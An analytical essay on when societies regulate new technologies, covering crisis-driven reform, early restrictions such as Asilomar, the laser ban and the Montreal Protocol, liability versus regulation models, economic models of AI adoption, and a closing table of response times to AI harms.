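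Balleisen also lists conditions that separate significant change from cosmetic change. They include how much the government had already invested in reforms that others had blocked, how severe the harm was, whether there were clear victims and villains, and whether people thought the same thing could happen to them. Several crises in a row can increase the pressure and give officials time to improve their ideas. The legal scholar Wiener (2014) adds that surprise matters, so an accident may cause more scandal in a society that has become safer.

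### Disasters that changed little

Balleisen, Bennear, Wiener and colleagues later studied oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In *Policy Shock*, they found responses ranging from cosmetic measures that masked inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. Balleisen had earlier suggested that the response to the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, which began with an explosion that killed 11 workers, might be a case of limited or cosmetic change.

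The conclusion of *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) lists mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises that led to no significant regulatory change. What counts as significant is debatable, since Congress reorganised the federal disaster agency after Katrina and passed a modest gun law in 2022 after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Major rules can also appear without a crisis, as the American programme against acid rain did in 1990.

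Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly chose crises that were followed by regulatory change, because they wanted to know how such change happens. Their cases therefore cannot show how often it happens. Suppose 10 disasters in 100 lead to a law, and two more laws pass without a disaster. A historian who studies only the 12 laws will find a disaster behind 10 of them and may conclude that disasters usually produce laws, even though 90 of the 100 disasters produced none.

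A law can also follow soon after a harm by coincidence. If there is a serious oil spill almost every year, nearly every oil law will come soon after one, whether or not the spill contributed to it.

Studies of long delays have a similar bias, because hazards that officials dealt with promptly rarely become famous. The European Environment Agency says that most of its cases are "false negatives", in which early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. Officials also heard warnings that turned out to be mistaken, so it is easier now than it was in 1922 to pick out the one professor who was right. The agency's 2013 volume includes a chapter on such false alarms. Leaded petrol, asbestos and tobacco show where a response can be delayed, but not how long governments usually take to respond.

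## Cases in which society acted before the harm

In a few cases, people restricted something before it had hurt anyone, or before it had hurt many people. These cases are the best evidence that societies sometimes act in time, although not all of the restrictions held, and it is not always clear that they prevented harm.

### Scientists who paused their own research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating recombinant DNA. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the first alarm to an experiment planned by Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Robert Pollack, a colleague at another institution, objected to Berg's work because he feared that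 tumour genes from a virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the work.

Others went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. A year later, Cohen and Boyer were among 11 scientists who signed an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

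In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended that most recombinant DNA research go ahead under strict safeguards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976. Laboratories doing the most hazardous work needed airlocks, protective clothing and showers at the exit. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Members of Congress introduced at least 16 bills on the subject, and none passed, but the NIH funded most of the research and could enforce its guidelines by withholding money.

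*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists everywhere observed the pause. Berg and Singer had both helped organise Asilomar, so they were not independent observers, but the National Library of Medicine gives the same account. Scientists followed the later guidelines less consistently. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes how a researcher in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a carrier that the NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. When the laboratory's directors announced the cloning that May, they did not mention the breach.

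By 1995, scientists had done millions of these experiments, most of them no longer regulated, without any documented hazard to public health. Berg and Singer accept that those who had seen no danger were right. According to the magazine Distillations, James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the pause "a silly emotional response". The episode shows that researchers can hold back before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't show that the pause prevented any harm.

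The organisers also limited the discussion to safety, leaving out the ethics of altering plants, animals and people, which they considered too speculative at the time. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, points out that Matthew Meselson, a prominent campaigner against biological weapons, was not there and could have helped the others understand the threat from such weapons.

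### A weapon banned before armies adopted it

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, recounts in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that the committee held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to establish what the lasers could do and how blindness compared with other battlefield injuries. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

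Outrage over landmines created the opportunity for a treaty on laser weapons. Governments agreed to hold a conference in Vienna in 1995 to tighten the rules on mines, and Sweden pressed them to leave room for a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol on lasers, and only the United States opposed it.

That spring, a Chinese company offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. Officials who had expected such weapons only in the distant future, if ever, began to take an interest. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July, and the Pentagon changed its position on September 1. Arkin (1995),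 in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year-old policy.

The protocol, which the conference adopted on October 13, bans the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, but not their production. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require a system of verification. The protocol also allows lasers that blind people incidentally, including when soldiers use them against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck notes that a laser aimed at binoculars leaves them intact and blinds the person holding them. In her view, this would be deliberate blinding and therefore illegal.

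The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser that same month, and the Chinese company seems to have withdrawn its own. The protocol took effect in 1998, and blinding lasers have not become standard equipment in any army. But American troops in Iraq later used "dazzlers", which are meant to blind people only briefly. Doswald-Beck had warned that any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one.

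She also wrote that since 1868 no weapon had been banned before its first use in battle. That may be slightly too strong, because Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported that the Red Cross believed a laser had blinded an American soldier in the 1991 Gulf War. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) says more cautiously that the ban came before the weapon was widely deployed.

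### Stopping most of the damage from ozone loss

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987, before researchers had proved that CFCs caused the hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out.

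Damage to the ozone layer had begun before governments acted, but most of the expected harm to people had not yet occurred. In a study of eight regions described by the Australian broadcaster SBS, ozone loss caused the most additional skin cancer in Queensland, but even there it accounted for only a few percent of cases. Without the Montreal Protocol, parts of Australia would have had 1,100 to 1,500 extra cases of skin cancer per million people in 2030.

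Madronich, Lee-Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Skin and Ocular Damage Avoided in the United States*, used a government model to compare the strengthened Montreal Protocol with a world without controls. They estimate that the treaty prevents 443 million skin cancer cases and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100. UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, says the current rules roughly double the health benefits of the original 1987 treaty, so much of the gain came from later amendments.

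These figures are much less certain than they look. An estimate published by UNEP for the same group of people gives 283 million cases and 1.6 million deaths. The scenario without controls also assumes that governments would never have acted. UNEP cites a NASA prediction that in such a scenario lighter-skinned people would have burned in about ten minutes by 2040, and governments would surely have done something by then. The treaty's main effect was probably to bring action forward by some years or decades, which still matters a great deal because the gases stay in the atmosphere for so long.

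Compliance has been good but not perfect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The monitoring stations made it possible to detect a violation that bystanders could not have seen.

### Approval before sale

Legislatures usually start requiring approval before sale in reaction to a disaster, as Congress did after the elixir deaths of 1937, but the requirement then helps prevent harm because it applies to every new product before the public can buy it. Thalidomide's American distributor had to apply to the FDA only because of the law that followed those deaths. That law let a drug go on sale automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected, and the FDA's Frances Kelsey repeatedly objected that the evidence of safety was incomplete. Since 1962, companies have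 had to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

Such a system can catch a danger nobody has thought of. If the dance hall's owner had been required to submit any new ceiling material for a fire test, the foam would probably have failed, even though no rule mentioned foam.

Testing catches common harms more reliably than rare ones. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including even one such case. Testing is also required only for the products that lawmakers specify, and the 1938 drug law did not cover leaded petrol.

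### A norm that one scientist broke

If someone edits the genes of an embryo, the resulting child can pass the changes on to later generations. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists thought nobody should even consider doing this in people unless it had a clear medical benefit and its safety was completely assured. Two years later, Cook-Deegan reported that making heritable genetic changes was a crime in Germany and that British regulators could not license it. In the United States, a federal committee had said only that it would not consider proposals to do so "at present".

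CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise method of editing genes, made the question urgent. In 2015, a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, urged scientists not to use CRISPR to make heritable changes in people. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 analysis, notes that the group presented Asilomar as a precedent.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He wanted to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had, although doctors already had a safe way to prevent a father from passing on the virus. Several scientists in the United States had known about his plans for months. Some had objected privately, but none had spoken out publicly.

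Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. The court also confirmed that a second pregnancy in his experiment had produced a third gene-edited child. China had guidelines against such experiments but no specific criminal law. In response to the breach, it introduced one that took effect in 2021, much as it might have done after a disaster.

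The norm's current strength is less clear. No births from other such experiments came to light in the next few years, but in 2025 start-ups in the United States began raising money for research on editing embryos.

### What the successes have in common

The table compares the three restrictions that largely held with the norm against heritable editing.

| | Who could break the rule | Where the line was | Alternatives | What people gave up |
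|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | Listed types of experiment | Other experiments, then weakened bacteria | Mostly time |
| Blinding lasers | A few states and arms makers | Weapons designed to blind | Other weapons | One new weapon |
| Ozone | A limited number of chemical producers | Listed gases | Replacement gases | Some of the expense of switching |
| Heritable editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Embryo screening, for most couples | Little medically so far, but a chance of fame |

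The norm against heritable editing was broken even though it drew a clear line and good alternatives existed, so these conditions are evidently not enough. The number of people who could break the rule seems to have mattered more. If each of 10 laboratories has a 1% chance of breaking a norm, the chance that at least one will is about 10%. With 100 laboratories, it is 63%. One edited birth also breaks the norm completely, whereas a factory that secretly makes CFCs leaves most of the treaty's benefit intact.

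Control over funding also helped. The NIH could enforce its DNA guidelines because nearly everyone doing the research depended on its funding. In fertility research, by contrast, Cook-Deegan describes how the government refused to fund work on in vitro fertilisation, so private clinics continued without federal oversight. A congressional agency concluded in 1988 that the refusal had removed the government's most direct way to influence the field.

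Negotiators had to work out exactly which lasers the ban would cover. The American proposal in Vienna covered lasers "specifically designed" to blind. The Americans meant to include weapons that also had other functions, but the French took "specifically" to mean "exclusively". The Red Cross insisted on spelling out the meaning, so the final text covers weapons designed to blind as their "sole combat function" or as "one of their combat functions". Without those words, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by adding a second use. As with the ban on chemical weapons, governments can more easily condemn a violation together if they agree on what counts as one.

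In the weeks when delegates at the same conference agreed to ban blinding lasers, their talks on landmines broke down, and they needed two further sessions to finish them. Landmines were killing and maiming people and had far more public attention. But armies already owned mines and relied on them, while hardly any army had a blinding laser to give up. Acting early can be easier because fewer people have come to depend on what is being banned.

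Restrictions can benefit those they apply to. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules on recombinant DNA around Boston helped the commercial biotechnology industry operate there. A company that follows an agreed safety rule can cite its compliance when neighbours object.

In all three successes, governments or colleagues also trusted experts who warned them of a harm they could not see. It probably helped that Cohen and Boyer were asking others to postpone work that the two of them also wanted to do. However, three successes and one failure are too few to show which of these features is essential, and people remember these cases partly because they were unusual.

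### Why prevented harm is hard to count

Successful prevention attracts less attention than failure because the people it saves can't be identified. Asbestos has identifiable victims, but nobody can name a person whom the Montreal Protocol saved from skin cancer. Suppose governments deal with 60 of 100 hazards in time. If historians write about 36 of the 40 failures but only 6 of the 60 successes, 86% of the recorded cases will be failures, although only 40% of all cases were.

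When an expected harm does not happen, people may also conclude that it was never going to. In 1994, critics of environmental regulation listed the destruction of the ozone layer as a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency, examines this case among 88 alleged false alarms. It builds on an earlier study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

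They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist. The table gives the totals from their list.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
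| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, the American swine flu vaccination of 1976, and the FDA's long reluctance to allow irradiated food. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced.

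Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the earlier study used questionable criteria to call uncertain risks "real". Cox argued that it treated some ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, and some deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values. If so, the study would have missed false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

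The definition also excludes harm from alarms that regulators rejected. The agency classed the MMR vaccine as an alarm without regulation. Vaccination rates in Britain fell even though health officials kept recommending the vaccine. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, was right about this damage in an article on the Cambridge Network site, but it wrongly complained that the agency had listed the vaccine as a case where "the jury is still out".

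The result depends heavily on the 32 uncertain cases. Of the other 32 cases, which Hansen and Tickner consider settled as either real risks or false alarms, 4 were false alarms, or one in eight. If half of the uncertain cases also turned out to be false alarms, the figure would be 20 out of 64, or nearly a third. Neither figure measures how often early action in general is a mistake, because the list began with critics' complaints. The review does show that many of the critics' favourite examples are weak.

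The recombinant DNA guidelines are not on the list. They arguably fit the definition, because an official body restricted the research and scientists later became confident that the feared danger did not exist. Yet many people consider Asilomar a success. The guidelines allowed most of the research to continue, and the NIH relaxed them as evidence accumulated.

The swine flu programme was harder to correct. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic, and experts unanimously advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole country. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this option.

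The epidemic did not come. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It occurred in roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. At those rates, 200 to 400 of the 40 million would develop the syndrome, compared with fewer than 40 without the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew at the time. Stockpiling the vaccine instead would have prevented the extra cases, but if the epidemic had come, many people might have fallen ill before doctors could vaccinate them.

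## When waiting for harm is good policy and when it is not

The American officials who ordered the swine flu vaccinations of 1976 had to decide before they knew whether acting or waiting would be the mistake. Anyone deciding whether to restrict something new before it has hurt people faces the same difficulty, and sometimes waiting is the better choice.

### The case for waiting

Lawmakers who write a rule early have to guess what the danger will be. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, it wrote rules for systems built for specific purposes. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the Commission did not anticipate general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and that negotiators were still arguing over these models in the final weeks of the talks.

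Many inventions also disappear before they can do much harm, so regulators who hurried to write rules for every promising idea would waste much of their effort. Margan explains in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* that regulators often delay on purpose, because they don't want to stifle a technology that is still developing and because good evidence comes only with wide use.

Early restrictions also harm people, such as patients who die while a good drug awaits approval. These patients are as hard to identify as the people whom the Montreal Protocol saved from skin cancer. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, an essay on the blog Soft Machines, argues that failing to innovate can also be irresponsible. But penalties that apply only after harm can also discourage inventors. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans,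 2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

Real use also reveals things that tests miss, such as a drug injury that affects one patient in 10,000. Waiting makes the most sense when the first harms are small, easy to trace and easy to stop. If a new bicycle lock is easy to pick, a few people lose their bicycles and complain, and shops stop selling it. A government would gain very little by testing every lock in advance.

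### Collingridge's dilemma

Other technologies are harder to withdraw. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling quote and assess his account in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, people can easily change or stop a technology, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow". Companies have built factories, customers have arranged their lives around the product, and both will resist a change.

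Some companies bring this about deliberately. Margan describes firms that start a business where the law is unclear or against them and grow as fast as they can, so that their customers will lobby for them and regulators will find them too big to ban. People call this strategy "Travis's law" after Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber.

A related difficulty, the pacing problem, is that a technology changes faster than the institutions meant to govern it. Verfassungsblog notes that a government can respond by speeding up its oversight or by slowing the technology down. But faster oversight would not solve Collingridge's dilemma, because even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would not know what to put in it. Delay can also lead to bad rules. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) warns that if safeguards fall too far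 behind, a public backlash may produce laws that are too strict.

Collingridge's answer was to expect mistakes and choose technologies that make them easy to correct. He favoured keeping several options open and avoiding projects that are huge, slow to build and expensive before they produce anything. A town with ten small generators can replace a faulty one, but it can't afford to replace a single large power station that took its whole budget. He also described how planners can trap themselves by building extra power stations in case demand grows. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity, and the resulting demand seems to prove the planners right.

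Critics have found gaps in Collingridge's approach. Genus and Stirling report the objection that he divided early from late too sharply, since people can still shape a technology midway through its development. They add that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how people with little power would get a say. His preference for small steps is also poorly suited to problems like climate change, which may need large changes quickly.

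The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, compared the dilemma with several decades of experience and found it less of an obstacle than it sounds. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, so chemists can predict much of what will be in its exhaust. Regulators usually start late in such cases but catch up.

Experts can sometimes control a technology well even when they cannot predict every way it might fail. Nobody could list every possible accident at a nuclear plant, so engineers build in several layers of protection. This is feasible because there are few plants, technically competent organisations run them, and almost everyone accepts the need for strict safety. Parson counts nuclear power and civil aviation as successes on the whole, despite Chernobyl, but acknowledges that a few decades may be too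 short to judge the risk of rare disasters.

The dilemma is more serious when scientists discover that a product causes harm in a previously unknown way, as they did with CFCs and the ozone layer. Even if the product is old, officials have to wait for researchers to agree, and the companies selling it have a strong incentive to prolong the argument. The dilemma is also serious when the danger depends on how people choose to use a technology, as with smartphones. A broad label such as "artificial intelligence" can make matters worse, because a rule that applies to everything under the label restricts harmless uses and misses dangerous ones.

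Parson expects such cases to become more common and recommends stricter controls earlier, even at the risk of regulating too much, provided regulators can adjust them as they learn. This would move some decisions from elected legislators to technical experts, and Parson accepts that it would raise questions of accountability.

### Paying afterwards or complying beforehand

A government that waits for harm can still influence a dance hall owner beforehand if he expects to pay for any injuries. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four considerations for choosing between such liability and regulation in advance.

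One consideration in choosing between liability and regulation is who knows more about the risk. A hall's owner probably knows his building better than an official does, which favours liability, but a government laboratory may know more about the foam on the ceiling. Another is whether the person who causes the harm could pay for it, and few hall owners could pay for twenty deaths. A third is whether the injurer would be sued at all, since victims may be unable to trace the harm or may each have lost too little to sue. The last is administrative cost. Courts deal only with cases in which somebody claims to have been hurt, while inspectors also have to visit halls that would never have had a fire.

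Suppose a sprinkler would cut the chance of a fire by 10 percentage points, and a fire would cause 200 in damage. The sprinkler is worth 0.1 × 200 = 20 to society. If the owner has only 50 in assets and victims would sue only half the time, it is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 50 = 2.5 to him, so he won't buy it if it costs more than 2.5.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares this weakness with the main weakness of regulation. In the model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how harm varies across firms and must set one standard for all of them.

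Suppose each of two firms has a 1/(1 + x) chance of an accident if it spends x on safety. An accident would do harm of 4 at the first firm and 196 at the second. The burden on society from a firm that could do harm h is its spending plus the expected harm, x + h/(1 + x), which is lowest when x = √h − 1. So the first firm should spend 1 and the second 13. A regulator who can't tell them apart will require both to spend 9, the best amount for the average harm of 100.

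| | Safer firm spends | More dangerous firm spends | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 13 | 30.0 |
| One standard for both | 9 | 9 | 38.0 |
| Liability, victims sue half the time | 0.4 | 8.9 | 31.9 |
| Liability, victims sue one time in ten | 0 | 3.4 | 51.7 |
| Minimum standard of 1, and victims sue half the time | 1 | 8.9 | 31.7 |

When victims sue half the time, liability does much better than the uniform standard, because each firm acts on what it knows about itself. When they sue only one time in ten, the uniform standard does better. Shavell found that using both together is generally best unless liability is very weak, and that the regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability. In the last row of the table, the standard makes the safer firm spend a little more, while the fear of lawsuits makes the riskier firm spend more than the standard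 requires.

Shavell thought that societies are broadly sensible in leaving ordinary accidents mostly to liability and regulating major hazards to health and the environment. Leaded petrol shows why such hazards need regulation, since no parent could have proved in court that a particular company's fuel had harmed their child.

### A two-period example

In Shavell's model, either the firms or the regulator always knows how dangerous the activity is. With a new technology, perhaps nobody knows, and whether to wait for harm then depends on how people could find out.

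Suppose a technology earns 10 in each of two periods if everyone uses it. There is a 10% chance that it is harmful and causes an irreversible loss of 200. Once everyone depends on it, nobody can withdraw it, so it keeps earning in the second period whether or not it is harmful. Gains in the second period count as much as gains in the first.

| Situation and choice | Sum | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Use it fully at once | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 200 | 0 |
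| Wait, and learn the truth without using it | 0 + 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Use it fully at once, when people can stop after a loss of 20 | 10 − 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 | 17 |
| Try it at one-tenth scale, when only use reveals the truth | 1 − 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 | 8 |

Using the technology at once is worth nothing on average, because the expected loss of 20 cancels out the earnings. Waiting gives up the first 10, but if laboratory tests can establish in the meantime whether the technology is safe, society will use it in the second period only if it is.

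If people can stop after losing 20, they do best to start at once. They earn 10, have a 10% chance of losing 20, and carry on only if nothing has gone wrong. At that risk, starting at once is better than waiting for the test results as long as they would lose less than 100 before stopping.

If people can find out whether the technology is harmful only by using it, waiting provides no information. Using it in the second period would still be worth 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10 on average, so a society that waited would never use it and would end with 0. A trial at one-tenth scale reduces both the earnings and the possible loss to a tenth. It loses 1 on average but makes the second period worth 9.

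A trial helps only if people notice the harm in time. Suppose the trial has a one-in-five chance of missing it. Society then has a 2% chance of adopting a harmful technology in full, which would earn 10 and lose 200. This lowers the trial's value by 0.02 × 190 = 3.8, to 4.2. If the chance of missing the harm is above about 42%, the trial does more harm than good. A five-year trial of asbestos would have missed mesothelioma almost every time.

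Irreversible damage is also central to the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The principle rules out the defence that makers of leaded petrol used for decades, but it doesn't require governments to ban everything that might be dangerous.

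Stronger versions of the principle require whoever introduces a product to prove that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these versions, taken literally, rule out every choice, because restrictions carry risks too. In the example, a government that banned anything with a 10% chance of serious harm would give up the 9 it could gain by testing first, and the 17 it could gain when people can stop.

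### Should a powerful technology spread slowly?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the same choice for a whole economy. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), in which case some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The more the technology has improved by then, the more damage it does.

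A sector should switch once its extra output is worth more than the expected loss. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the value of everything that would follow. The sectors that could do the least damage therefore switch first. The others follow as years pass without a disaster and people can become more confident that none is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which a new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, after 20 years on average. If it struck, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop, and the damage would be between one and five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, the best path to full adoption takes about 40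 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly for two reasons. Faster improvement makes a disaster more damaging, and it also puts most of the technology's benefits far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them. Although the faster technology should finish spreading later, it should start sooner. With these numbers, the paper's formula implies that the first sectors should switch after about 9 years if the technology improves by 3.8% a year, compared with about 18 years at 2.6%.

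These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nobody gains by adopting it in the first year, which partly explains the slow start. The growth rate of 3.8% is very close to the model's 4% discount rate, and the best rate of adoption falls towards zero as the two rates converge. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than its output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret the results with caution.

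Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that firms will adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage depends less on exact numbers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, likewise conclude that an unregulated market is unlikely to manage AI's risks in society's best interest. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector for the damage its firms would otherwise ignore. A government that lacks the information to do this could let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and make high-risk ones wait.

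### Gans's reply

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's danger at the same speed no matter how few people use it. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover a harm only by using the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before people use AI in earnest.

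In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the scale of use, so full use is certain to reveal it and one-tenth use has a 10% chance. Suppose a technology earns 10 in each of two periods but does damage of 100 per period if it is harmful. If nobody could learn anything along the way, it would be worth using only if the chance of harm were below 10%. If people learn from the first period and can stop, the value of starting at once is

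10 − 100μ + (1 − μ) × 10,

where μ is the chance that the technology is harmful. This is positive whenever μ is below about 18%. The chance to learn therefore justifies using some technologies that look like a bad bet at first.

The table shows how being able to learn changes the best level of early use. An optimist here is someone who already expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| | Use can be reversed | Use cannot be reversed |
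|---|---|---|
| Only use reveals harm | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist who is not too gloomy |
| People can learn without use | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The two sides therefore disagree more about facts than about logic. Gans's model also supports delay when people can study the danger without using the technology and cannot undo its adoption. There is no argument for delay if they can undo it and using the technology is the only way to learn about the danger.

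Gans's assumption about small trials is pessimistic. Under it, one-tenth use reveals a harm only 10% of the time, which makes the trial in the two-period example worse than no trial. This is why the best choice in his model is either full adoption or none when use is reversible. Yet in an opinion piece, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments as an alternative to pausing AI development. That recommendation makes sense if a well-designed experiment reveals much more than its size would suggest, which seems likely when researchers are looking for a particular harm.

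Leaded petrol spread so widely that researchers had hardly anyone unexposed for comparison, which counts against the idea that people learn about a technology quickly when it is widely used. When a technology reaches some schools or towns before others, those still without it form a comparison group, so researchers can sometimes learn more from slower adoption than from faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman mention experiments in a few sectors as a subject for future work.

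### When harm grows faster than the response

In both models, people who can stop do so as soon as they learn of the harm. Real institutions take longer. If a harm doubles every d years and the response takes L years, the harm grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

before the response takes effect.

| Harm doubles every | Growth during a 3-year response | Growth during an 18-month response |
|---|---|---|
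| 3 years | 2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 6 months | 64-fold | 8-fold |

A three-year delay that does modest damage when a harm grows slowly can be disastrous when it grows quickly. Delay can also change which choice is better in the two-period example, where starting at once was worth 17 if people could stop after losing 20. If that loss grows eightfold to 160 before they stop, starting at once is worth only 10 − 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 10 = 3, so waiting for test results, which is worth 9, is better.

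The formula applies only while the harm itself keeps doubling. Verfassungsblog notes that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT two months, but these figures measure adoption, not harm. If the number of users doubles while injuries per user fall by half, total harm stays the same. Harm can also change independently of capability, since a technology can become twice as capable without doing more damage, or do far more damage with no new capability once criminals learn to use it.

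The growth of harm also has limits. If a tenth of the people a product could injure have already been injured, the number of victims can grow at most tenfold. Users learn to protect themselves, and companies may fix a fault before any law requires it. Officials can sometimes suspend sales within days while they spend three years on a permanent rule, and then the delay that matters is the few days before the suspension.

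The formula doesn't help with a single sudden catastrophe, because there is no small early harm to measure. To estimate d for other harms, people need counts of injuries or losses over time, which are often much harder to find than figures on users or performance.

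## How quickly governments have responded to harms from AI

The known harms from AI are recent, so most steps between the first victims and the first rules have clear dates. In the table, a rule counts as enforceable from the day someone could face a penalty for breaking it, whether or not anyone did.

| Harm and government | Start of the count | Rule | Enforceable from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
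| Sexual deepfakes, US federal government | December 2017, early press report | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | May 2025 for people who publish them, May 2026 for platforms | 7 years 5 months, 8 years 5 months |
| Companion chatbots, California | February 2024, death of a 14-year-old user | SB 243, October 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year 10 months |
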